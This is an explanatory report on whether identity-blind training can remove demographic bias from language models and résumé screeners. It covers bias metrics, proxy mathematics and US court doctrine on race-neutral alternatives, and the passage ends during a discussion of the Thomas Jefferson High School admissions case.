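# Can identity-blind training remove demographic bias from language models?

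## What demographic bias is, and what it means for training to be identity-blind

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Employers and others now use these models to help judge people. A model shows demographic bias when its outputs disadvantage or stereotype people by race, sex or a similar trait. Identity-blind training tries to reduce that bias without using anyone's race or sex. It appeals to developers who have no identity data or who fear that using it would itself count as discrimination. Whether it can work depends largely on what "bias" and "using" mean, and people disagree about both.

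An employer might use a model to score every résumé from 0 to 100 and have recruiters call only the applicants who score above 70. Real software does this kind of screening. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which makes human-resources software, must face claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies.

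Race, sex and national origin are protected attributes, which means the law forbids employers and others to base certain decisions on them. A résumé may reveal one directly, with a "Ms" or a "she/her". It will also contain proxies, features that are not themselves protected attributes but are statistically associated with one, such as a women's college, a postcode in a segregated city or a hobby. It usually lacks a group label, a record attached to the résumé that gives the applicant's protected group, so the developer of a scoring model may have thousands of past résumés without any group labels.

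### How a model is made, and where bias gets in

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. This doesn't require recording anyone's race or sex, but the model still learns associations with them, because predicting text well requires reproducing which words tend to occur together.

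Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured this in more than 780 snapshots of models saved at different points in their training. Their tests pair a stereotyped sentence with its opposite ("Italy is full of lazy people" and "Italy is full of diligent people") and count how often the model gives the stereotype the higher probability. A neutral model would do so half the time. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining, about when general language ability was taking shape. The model most strongly preferred stereotypes whose words occur together most often in its training text. Changing the text did not help consistently. Leaving out the Reddit portion of one corpus brought gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but moved race scores up on one and down on the other.

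Next, in fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of examples of the task. For the résumé scorer, these might be old résumés paired with what happened to each applicant. If past recruiters rejected qualified women, a model that accurately imitates them will too. The outcome data can be biased even when the recruiters were fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an employer who uses references from previous bosses to judge whether applicants are reliable. If those bosses called women unreliable for absences they forgave in men, a model trained on their references will reproduce that bias.

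In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. The reward model's scores then guide the language model's training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one reward model on identical responses to prompts that differed only in a stated race or gender. A response scored about 0.24 higher, on the reward model's scale, when the stated race was white rather than black, and higher by about the same amount when the stated gender was male rather than female. A flat bonus does no harm under GRPO, a training algorithm that compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt, because all of those responses get the bonus. But the paper also found a smaller effect that does not cancel out. A response scored roughly 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender)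 higher under the prompt the language model had written it for than under the prompt with the other identity, so training rewards the model for fitting its response to the identity in the prompt. Reward models also perform worse on African American Language. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that preference datasets contain little of it and suggests this as a plausible cause.

It is unclear how far later training stages can undo biases from pretraining. Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores stayed roughly level from the end of pretraining onwards, and *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that biases from pretraining persisted through longer preference training and a change of preference data. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by contrast, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models screen applicants. The only model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names, while those from 2024 onwards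 showed either no significant gap or a tilt towards Black-sounding names. They attribute this difference to changes in post-training (everything after pretraining), which is a reasonable guess, but they compared finished models with one another and never the same model before and after a stage. Their results may also be compatible with the earlier findings, because a model could keep its stereotyped associations between words and still have learned not to act on them when the question is plainly about hiring.

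### Three measures of bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the employer, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women could do the job well. Three scoring models produce these shortlists:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Effect of swapping the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, all qualified | 24, all qualified | 16 points, favouring men | none | none |
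| Model B | 40, all qualified | 40, of whom 30 qualified | none | 20 points, favouring women | a woman's name raises the score |
| Model C | 40, all qualified | 15, all qualified | 25 points, favouring men | 30 points, favouring men | none |

The gap in selection rates is the difference between the percentages of each group that a model advances, regardless of qualifications. Model A advances 40% of the men and 24% of the women, a gap of 16 percentage points.

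The gap in true positive rates, or TPR-gap, looks only at people who deserved to get through. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, used it to test programs that guess a person's occupation from an online biography. For the résumé scorer, it is

$$P(\text{advanced} \mid \text{woman, qualified}) - P(\text{advanced} \mid \text{man, qualified}).$$

Model A advances 40 of 50 qualified men and 24 of 30 qualified women, which is 80% of each, so its TPR-gap is zero. Model C advances only half of the qualified women. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that such a gap worsens an existing imbalance whenever the smaller group has the lower rate. In this example, women are 37.5% of the qualified applicants but 27% of Model C's shortlist.

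For the third measure, the tester changes only the identity cues in a résumé, such as the name and pronouns, and records how the output changes. Model B fails because it adds points for a woman's name. The employer deletes names and pronouns before Model C receives a résumé, so its output doesn't change and it passes. Its shortlist is still lopsided because it marks down résumés that list women's colleges.

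Better engineering cannot repair both Model A and Model B. A group's selection rate equals $\text{TPR} \times q + \text{FPR} \times (1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the group that is qualified and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people who get through. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of $q$, their selection rates must differ, unless the model is no better than chance. With Model A's numbers, the difference is $0.8 \times (0.5 - 0.3)$, or 16 points. An employer who thinks the 50% and 30% qualification rates result from discrimination, or from biased records of who is "qualified", will trust the TPR-gap less and selection rates more.

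Such conflicts also occur in real data. COMPAS, a tool that many American states use to predict reoffending, does not base its predictions on race. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which was the maker's test of fairness. Computer scientists then proved that, except in highly unusual circumstances, an imperfect tool cannot pass that test and also wrongly flag both groups at the same rate if the groups reoffend at different rates.

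Swap tests also have problems, mainly in choosing what to swap and which output to measure. Gao and colleagues changed only the applicant's name and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models they tested favoured women over men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models for salary estimates, with each model playing two kinds of recruiter. The male version of a résumé got a higher estimate in all ten combinations, by 1% to 3%. When the same models listed suitable jobs, they leaned only slightly towards management for men, so a test of the job lists alone would have found very little difference. Part of the salary gap came from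 the wording, because the female versions also had adjectives such as "empathetic" where the male ones had "decisive". When Keita and colleagues held those adjectives fixed, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

### Five places where identity can enter

Developers might mean several things by "identity-blind", because identity can enter a model's development and use at five points.

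1. The input at the time of use. The résumé may arrive with a name, a pronoun or a ticked box for race, or the employer may strip these out. Stripping them leaves the proxies, from which, as *Beyond the Name* (2026) notes, researchers have recovered applicants' ethnicity.
2. Labels on training examples. The developer may attach a group label to each past résumé and use it to correct the model during training. A label-free method does without.
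3. The design of the method. A developer with no group labels can still write a list of gendered words for the model to disregard, or train on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. No record of any real person's sex goes in, but somebody chose sex as the thing to neutralise.
4. Evaluation and choice between models. Computing a selection gap or a TPR-gap requires knowing, or guessing, the group of each person in the test. A developer may then keep whichever of several equally accurate models has the smallest gap.
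5. The developer's purpose. A change that mentions no group may exist because the developer wants to help one, or to harm one.

Most real methods are blind at only some of these places. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, describes "disparate learning processes", a family of methods that use race during training but withhold it from the finished model. Several vendors of screening tools advertise that they work this way. These methods are blind in their input but not in their training labels. *What's in a Name?* (2019) does roughly the reverse. Its methods reduce bias in occupation guessing without access to protected attributes. On the original biographies, with names included, one of them cut the typical TPR-gap between the sexes from 0.173 to 0.165. Measuring this small gain required knowing the sex of the people in the test set.

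Or suppose the employer discovers that supervisors rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and deletes those ratings from its training data. The resulting model never receives anyone's race, and its training needs no group labels. But the employer considered race both when it looked for the problem and when it decided to fix it. *Race-Aware Algorithms* also describes a sinister counterpart, in which a designer uses racial data to find close proxies for a group, then trains a model to exclude people who have them. That model is also blind to race when it is used. Whether a court would call any of these methods neutral is a separate question that depends largely on when and how race was considered.

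### Whether fairness means ignoring identity

Some people hold that fair treatment means treatment that ignores identity. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this principle anti-classification and write it as a condition on a decision rule $d$. The information the rule receives about a person, $x$, consists of a protected part, $x_p$, and the rest, $x_u$. The rule satisfies anti-classification if $d(x) = d(x')$ whenever $x_u = x'_u$, so that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same answer. The swap test is an attempt to check this condition without looking inside the rule.

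There are good reasons to accept the principle. It protects everyone on the same terms, which fits American discrimination law. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) describes that law as symmetrical and notes that many of its landmark cases had white men as plaintiffs. The principle also clearly rules out the preference for Black and female applicants in newer models. Gao and colleagues say that a screener which systematically prefers either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

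Corbett-Davies and Goel reject anti-classification as a general rule because the same fact can predict different things in different groups. Women reoffend violently less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose and may lead to harsher treatment. Wisconsin uses sex-specific scores for this reason. *Race-Aware Algorithms* relays a hiring example in which, for cultural reasons, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in another go into finance. An identity-blind model that has learned to favor finance will misjudge applicants from the first group, and if that group is smaller, the errors may barely lower the model's overall accuracy.

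Other critics think blindness gives wrong answers about the world. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a model should treat all groups identically. They point out that a synagogue may lawfully restrict some posts to Jews, and that the American draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that always treats groups the same is sometimes wrong. This objection is weaker against a blind résumé scorer, because most of the paper's questions are about groups rather than choosing between individual applicants, and in half of them the right answer is to treat the groups alike.

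A more radical objection is that a trait such as sex can't be separated from the features associated with it, so a model can't be blind to the trait alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a model that prefers mathematics graduates for programming jobs. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in a given society, then a model that rewards the degree is responding to sex, even if the developer removed sex from the data. Weinberger disagrees, and argues that one can still isolate the signals of a trait and study their effects. The swap test depends on something like Weinberger's view, because it assumes that a tester can change an applicant's apparent sex without changing anything else.

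The critics' practical argument is stronger. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports a consensus among researchers that blinding a model to race or sex does not by itself prevent biased results, and adds that discarding this information makes bias harder to detect. Someone who believes in equal treatment can accept both points and still want names hidden from a model that scores résumés. Gao and colleagues hold models to a standard of identical treatment, but they had to put race and sex into every test résumé to find out which models met it.

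## What the mathematics says about deleting identity and keeping its proxies

The most direct way to make training identity-blind is to delete the protected attribute from the data and change nothing else. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) uses a definition from Kusner and colleagues, which requires that the attribute play no explicit part in calculating a score or choosing the cut-off. The employer with the résumé scorer would strip names, pronouns and ticked boxes from its old résumés, train the model on what remained, and keep the same cut-off of 70 for everyone.

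In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call ignoring group membership "fairness through blindness" and describe how to defeat it. A decision-maker can replace an explicit test for membership with another test that picks out nearly the same people. They call this discrimination based on redundant encoding, because the data also contain the attribute in another form. For instance, deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predict his own. This kind of discrimination can happen without anyone planning it or knowing that the encoding exists.

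### How weak clues add up

Most features are much less revealing than a circle of friends. The textbook chapter *Classification* notes that visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is very weak evidence, but a browsing history contains many such features, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately.

Bayes' rule shows how the evidence accumulates. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, writes it in terms of odds, which for sex and a single clue gives

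$$\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{clue})}=\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{man})}\times\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}.$$

The middle fraction is the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the clue. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and each résumé contains five clues that each point to the right sex 75% of the time. Each clue has a Bayes factor of 3. If the clues are independent within each sex, their factors multiply, so five that agree give odds of $3^5$, or 243 to 1. Usually they do not all agree, but a simple majority vote is still right with probability

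$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.75)^k(0.25)^{5-k}\approx 0.90.$$

Even 101 clues that are each right only 55% of the time give a majority vote that is right about 84% of the time.

Real clues overlap, which slows this down. A graduate of a women's college is more likely than other women to list a women's sports team, so the team adds little evidence once the college is known. Members of small groups are also harder to identify. A Bayes factor of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but a probability of 3% only to about 8.5%. Measuring how accurately models recover identity from real résumés takes experiments such as *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies as the clues.

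### How much of a biased gap survives

A model's ability to recover identity, harmless by itself, matters when the training labels are biased, because identity then helps the model predict those labels.

Suppose two groups of equal size are equally qualified, but past recruiters hired 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, based on group alone. The employer then deletes the group from its records. The only informative line left on the résumés is membership in a club, which 20% of the first group and 80% of the second list. The club has nothing to do with the job.

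A model that learns to predict hiring gives each résumé the hiring rate of past résumés like it. One in five applicants who list the club comes from the first group, so applicants who list it score $0.2\times40\%+0.8\times20\%=24\%$. Applicants who do not list it score $0.8\times40\%+0.2\times20\%=36\%$. The first group therefore averages 33.6% and the second 26.4%. Deleting identity cuts the gap from 20 points to 7.2.

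Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general version of this calculation. They write about insurers, whom European rules forbid to set prices by gender. For an outcome $Y$, permitted features $x$ and group $a$, the best blind prediction is

$$E[Y\mid x]=\sum_a E[Y\mid x,a]\,P(a\mid x).$$

This is an average of the predictions that a model with access to group would make, weighting each by the probability that a person with features $x$ belongs to that group. A blind model that predicts well has in effect learned those probabilities, even without being trained to predict group.

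When the labels depend on group alone, the formula also shows how much of the gap survives. Let $A$ be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, let $\pi$ be the first group's share of applicants, and let $p=P(A=1\mid x)$. If recruiters hired the groups at rates $h_1$ and $h_0$, the blind score is $h_0+(h_1-h_0)\,p$. The gap between the groups' average scores is then the original gap, $h_1-h_0$, multiplied by $E[p\mid A=1]-E[p\mid A=0]$. Since $p$ is the probability that $A=1$, $E[pA]=E[p^2]$, and so

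$$E[p\mid A=1]-E[p\mid A=0]=\frac{E[p^2]}{\pi}-\frac{\pi-E[p^2]}{1-\pi}=\frac{E[p^2]-\pi^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}.$$

In the club example $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8, so the surviving share is $0.09/0.25$, or 36%. If the text contains no information about group, $p$ is the same for everyone and nothing survives. As recoverability approaches certainty, $p$ approaches $A$ and the whole gap comes back. For two equal groups and one two-way clue that is right equally often for both, the numbers are:

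| How often the clue is right | Share of the gap that survives | What becomes of a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 points |
| 60% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| 75% | 25% | 5 points |
| 80% | 36% | 7.2 points |
| 90% | 64% | 12.8 points |
| 99% | 96% | 19.2 points |

The five clues that were each right 75% of the time preserve about 68% of the gap between the two groups, slightly more than a single 90% clue does, because the model also uses how strongly the five agree. When the clues are equally strong, deletion protects a small group better than a large one. If the second group made up only 3% of applicants, the same club would preserve about 6% of the gap, since most people who listed it would still belong to the first group.

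These figures are average scores, and the gap between the groups can be much larger on a shortlist. If the employer calls back the top half of the applicants, it takes everyone who scored 36% and nobody who scored 24%. It therefore calls back 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, a gap of 60 percentage points. Deletion still helps, because a model given each applicant's group would have filled the shortlist entirely from the first group.

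Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how biased labels and proxies interact on real data. In five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They then trained models without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. To measure how strong the proxies were, they trained a second model to predict the attribute from the same features, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

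Ceccon and colleagues flipped women's positive labels in Adult, an income dataset where the proxies for gender scored 0.93. Flipping a fifth of these labels raised the TPR-gap from 8 points to 21, and flipping all of them raised it to 55. In Folktables, an employment dataset where the proxies for ethnicity scored only 0.68, flipping a fifth of the labels left the gap at 5 points. Flipping all of them raised it to 9, a change that was not statistically significant. As they removed the strongest proxies from Adult one at a time, flipping labels affected the gap less and less.

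In Folktables, the false labels still lowered the true positive rate for both groups, including the advantaged one, because a model that can hardly tell the groups apart will apply what it learned from one to the other. A small gap may therefore mean that a blind model has become worse for both groups.

### When deletion works, and what removing proxies costs

Deleting identity removes the bias completely when identity affects the output directly and nothing left in the text stands in for it. If a model adds points for a woman's name, and men's and women's résumés are otherwise alike, removing the names removes the bonus. *Classification* notes that researchers sometimes choose a few features to be roughly independent of one another, in which case the deleted attribute may have no good substitute. Deletion is much less promising for free text.

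If the labels are biased and proxies remain, deletion fails to the extent the formula describes, and it can fail entirely. Suppose the recruiters had disliked the club itself and marked down anyone who listed it, from either group. An applicant's group would then add no predictive information beyond the club listing, so a blind model would reproduce the entire resulting gap.

The employer could also delete the club. Everyone would then score 30%, and the model would lose no useful information, since the club is irrelevant to the job. But many proxies do carry legitimate information. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, gives the example of credit history length, which helps predict repayment but also reveals age.

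Deleting a proxy can make a model less accurate. Suppose the labels are accurate, men and women apply in equal numbers, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women have taken a programming course. Among both men and women, 70% of those who took the course can do the job well, compared with 30% of those who didn't. A blind model gives the men an average score of 54% and the women 42%. Once the course is known, sex has no further bearing on performance, so the model does not use the course to guess anyone's sex. Deleting the course closes the 12-point gap, but the model then classifies 52% of applicants correctly, down from 70%.

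Lindholm and colleagues make the same point about insurance. In their example, a claim depends only on permitted characteristics, so the blind price equals the best price an insurer could set with full information. That price still varies between groups, and it fails all three common statistical tests of group fairness they consider. If regulators required prices to be independent of group, one insurer would have to ignore a characteristic that a competitor could use, merely because their customers differed.

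Developers can modify a proxy instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. A lender could cap the recorded length of credit histories, so that a very long one no longer reveals that a borrower is old but a short one still informs the lending decision. Sharma generalises this by training a correction for each proxy, and reports that on synthetic and public data the corrected feature revealed less about group membership than the original and gave better predictions than deleting the feature. Training the correction requires group labels or estimates of them, but using it does not.

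An employer that doesn't know applicants' groups cannot easily tell which proxies should be treated this way. In its records, the club and the course are both résumé lines that predict the label. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a test for an auditor who does know the groups. The auditor trains one model with the protected attribute and one without it, then compares how heavily each relies on the suspect feature. The model trained with the attribute gives club membership no weight, while the other deducts 12 points for it. Both models add 40 points for the course.

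The comparison also suggests that deleting identity before training causes the model to rely on the club. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a remedy that keeps identity in during training. The insurer fits predictions with the protected attribute included, then averages each customer's predictions over the groups, using fixed weights that do not depend on that customer's other features, so the finished model doesn't use the customer's own identity. With equal weights, every applicant in the club example would score $0.5\times40\%+0.5\times20\%=30\%$, and the programming course would keep its full value.

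### Training with group labels and withholding them later

Disparate learning processes likewise use identity in training but not in prediction, but many have the more ambitious aim of bringing the groups' selection rates together. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that a model trained this way either still treats the groups differently or does something arguably worse.

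If the other features $x$ determine the group $z$ exactly, so that $z=g(x)$ for some function $g$, then any rule $f(x,z)$ that uses the group can be rewritten as $f(x,g(x))$. A powerful enough model can therefore apply a different standard to each group without being given anyone's group. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to treat the rewritten rule with less suspicion than the original.

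If the features only partly reveal an applicant's gender, the model can raise women's selection rate only by rewarding features that are more common among women, and it will reward those features in men too. Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring data for 2,000 applicants, in which employers had hired on work experience alone. On average, the women had less experience and longer hair. A standard method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving credit for long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their places because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair were hired.

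Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is guessing). Even so, of the 43 test applicants who lost their places when the method was applied, five were women whose records resembled those of men.

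This applies to more than one algorithm. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) derives the best blind predictor under a requirement of equal outcomes and finds that its output depends on only two numbers for each person. One measures how much more typical the person's features are of one group than of the other. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers the resulting incentives. A method that favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, disadvantages women who enter male-dominated subfields.

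Lipton and colleagues prove that using a separate cut-off for each group is at least as accurate as any other rule that selects the same proportion of each group. The most accurate way to fill those proportions is to select the people in each group with the highest probability of success, because any other rule replaces some of them with people less likely to succeed. In the admissions data, the blind method could raise the women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of the men's. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and roughly 100% when accuracy was allowed to fall by less than one more percentage point. The theorem concerns selection rates and does not directly cover the TPR-gap. Separate cut-offs also require the employer to know and use each applicant's group.

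### What biased labels leave out

Developers without group labels cannot use separate cut-offs or these training methods. In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (2024), Ni, Han and colleagues argue that biased target labels limit most of the remaining methods, because they still train the model to match those labels. They trained a simple model on COMPAS records without race and sorted its predictions by confidence. Where confidence was below 0.6, error rates for the two racial groups differed by at most 13 percentage points. Where it was above 0.8, and one would hope for the best predictions, they differed by 35 to 37 points.

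Biased labels would produce that pattern, but it is weak evidence for them. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a model trained on accurate labels will also make more confident predictions of reoffending for one group, and its errors will differ most between the groups among those predictions.

Ni and colleagues' method uses a model that starts from low-confidence examples to moderate one that starts from high-confidence examples. On COMPAS, it reduced the average gap in true and false positive rates to 17.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the best rival method and about 23 for two forms of worst-case training, which concentrates on the people for whom a model does worst. On a dataset about incomes, the gap was 5.8 points, compared with 10.3 for the best rival. But a version without the moderating model had a smaller gap there, 4.8 points, so it is unclear how much the moderation contributes.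 All these gaps are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. If the COMPAS labels are biased, as Ni and colleagues believe, a model could have no gap and still be unfair.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. In the club example, the groups were equally qualified and the recruiters discriminated. The employer's records could look the same if 40% of one group and 20% of the other had been qualified and fair recruiters had hired exactly those people. Group labels would show the 20-point gap but not its cause. Deciding which applicants deserve the same treatment requires a judgement from outside the data.

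Dwork and colleagues make that judgement an explicit part of their alternative to blindness. They ask a regulator or a civil rights organisation, say, to supply a public measure $d(x,y)$ of how different any two people are for the task at hand. A decision rule $M$, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, must then satisfy

$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Two applicants who are equally suited to a job must have nearly the same chance of an interview, whatever clubs they list. Dwork and colleagues concede that obtaining such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They expect that existing machine-learning techniques could help to build it for people within the same group, but that comparing people from different groups may require human insight.

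## What United States courts count as a race-neutral alternative

A selective school can stop asking applicants their race and still change the racial mix of its classes, for example by favoring applicants from certain postcodes. The postcode then serves as a deliberately chosen proxy for race. For decades American courts treated such rules as the lawful alternative to using race. Judges now disagree about whether a school may adopt such a rule to change its racial mix, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to settle part of the dispute.

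### Where the idea comes from

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 holds institutions that take federal money, such as Harvard, to the same standard. If such an institution classifies people by race, a court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the institution to show that it has a compelling goal and that its use of race is narrowly tailored to that goal.

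Race-neutral alternatives came into the law through narrow tailoring, because a school doesn't need to classify anyone by race if it can reach its goal without doing so. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court let the University of Michigan's law school count race as one factor among many, but required schools to consider workable race-neutral alternatives seriously and in good faith. *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2013) set a stricter standard, under which judges had to determine for themselves, rather than relying on the university's judgment, that no workable race-neutral alternative would bring the educational benefits of diversity.

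Texas already had a race-neutral alternative in a state law that guaranteed places at its public universities to students near the top of their class in any Texas high school. Because many of those schools enrolled mostly one racial group, the law brought in students of several races without mentioning race. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 2013 that only an ostrich could regard such alternatives as unconscious of race. When the case returned in 2016, Justice Anthony Kennedy acknowledged in the majority opinion that the law's basic purpose was to boost minority enrolment. Nobody had challenged the law, and he did not treat that purpose as a flaw.

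In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), usually called *SFFA*, the Court then ended most use of race itself in university admissions. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had given some applicants credit for their race. The Court held that the universities' goals were too vague for judges to measure, and that their programmes used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end point.

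Under *SFFA*, a university may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as it judges each applicant on his or her experiences as an individual. But it may not use essays "or other means" to rebuild the system that the Court struck down. Quoting an 1867 decision, the Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly."

The majority did not say whether a school may choose a neutral rule because of its racial effects. Two of the justices who joined it seemed fairly open to neutral alternatives. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that governments can still act against the effects of past discrimination without classifying people by race. Neil Gorsuch cited trial evidence from Students for Fair Admissions itself that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix without using race if it favoured poorer applicants half as strongly as recruited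 athletes and stopped favouring the children of donors, alumni and staff.

### Neutral in form, in purpose and in effect

"Race-neutral" can mean three things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

A rule is neutral in form if it does not sort people by race, a condition Corbett-Davies and Goel call anti-classification. It is neutral in purpose if its adopters did not choose it because of how it would affect a racial group. It is neutral in effect if it burdens no group more than another, and judging that requires choosing a baseline.

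A rule can have one kind of neutrality and lack another:

| Rule | Form | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's credit for race | not neutral | not neutral | not neutral |
| Texas's guaranteed university places | neutral | not neutral | depends on the comparison |
| Alabama's ban on voting after "crimes of moral turpitude" | neutral | not neutral | not neutral |
| Massachusetts's preference for veterans in state jobs (as regards sex) | neutral | neutral | not neutral |

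Mills's *Brief for Students for Fair Admissions as Amicus Curiae*, which the group filed in August 2026, mentions an Alabama rule that took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime involving moral turpitude. The rule disenfranchised about ten times as many Black people as white people, and the delegates who wrote it had openly said that they wanted to establish white supremacy. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1985. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld Massachusetts's hiring preference for veterans, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men.

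### The test for rules that are neutral in form

*Feeney* built on *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), in which a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court held in that earlier case that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the Constitution and that a challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Under *Feeney*, officials who foresaw the effect on a group had such a purpose only if they acted at least partly "because of" it, not merely "in spite of" it.

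A court that applies these cases to a school's admissions rule works roughly as follows.

1. If the rule classifies applicants by race, or officials apply a neutral rule differently to different races, the court goes straight to strict scrutiny.
2. Otherwise the challenger must show that a racial purpose was a motivating factor. It need not have been the only one. Evidence can include the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, officials' statements and the rule's effects.
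3. In most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter, the challenger must also show a discriminatory effect. Judges often call this "disparate impact", but here it is part of proving intentional discrimination and not a separate claim.
4. The school can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the racial purpose.
5. If it cannot, strict scrutiny applies. If the challenger failed at step 2 or 3, the school needs only a rational link between its rule and a legitimate goal, which is much easier to show.

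This test binds public bodies and, through Title VI, those that take federal money; private employers and model developers answer mainly to other statutes.

A racial motive can be hard to prove even when officials have spoken crudely. *Brief in Opposition* (Barley, Sagar and McKay, 2026) cites the recent Supreme Court case *Mullin v. Doe*, which concerned the government's decision to end temporary protection for Haitians living in the United States. Officials had called Haiti a "shithole country", but the Court held that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive, because the administration's general stance on immigration was a strong race-neutral explanation.

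### Rules that survived in Virginia and Boston

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Virginia, used to select students with three standardised tests, a further written exam and teacher recommendations. In 2019 its students were 71.5% Asian American and 19.5% white. The next year it offered places to at most ten Black students. The chair of the school board then said that the district "needed to be explicit" about addressing the under-representation of Black and Hispanic students, as Judge Robert King recounts in the Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023).

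The Fairfax County School Board dropped the admissions tests for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology. It now divides about 450 of the 550 places among the region's public middle schools and opens the other 100 to all applicants, according to Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024). Applications omit the student's name, race and sex, according to the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore. The policy is therefore identity-blind when applied, but board members had discussed race when they called for change.

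JD Supra reports that Asian Americans received 65% to 75% of offers under the old policy and 54.36% under the new one. A group of parents sued, and a district court ruled for them. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and several nearby states, reversed that ruling two to one in May 2023.

To judge effect, the majority asked whether Asian Americans found it harder to get in than other applicants did, and refused to compare the new offers with the old ones. Asian Americans made up 48.59% of applicants, according to the opinion as quoted in an article critical of the court's approach on the legal commentary site Verdict (2023). Dividing a group's share of offers by its share of applicants gives its success rate relative to the average applicant. This ratio was 1.12 for Asian Americans, who did better than everyone else, and 0.94 for white students, who made up 23.86% of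 applicants and received 22.36% of offers. The majority's test is essentially a comparison of selection rates, like the one between men and women on the résumé scorer's shortlist.

The majority found that the board's purpose was to widen access and that it had not set out to disadvantage Asian Americans. Judge Allison Rushing dissented. She thought the majority's measure of effect would let governments pass neutral laws for openly racial reasons, as long as the targeted group ended up no worse off than other groups.

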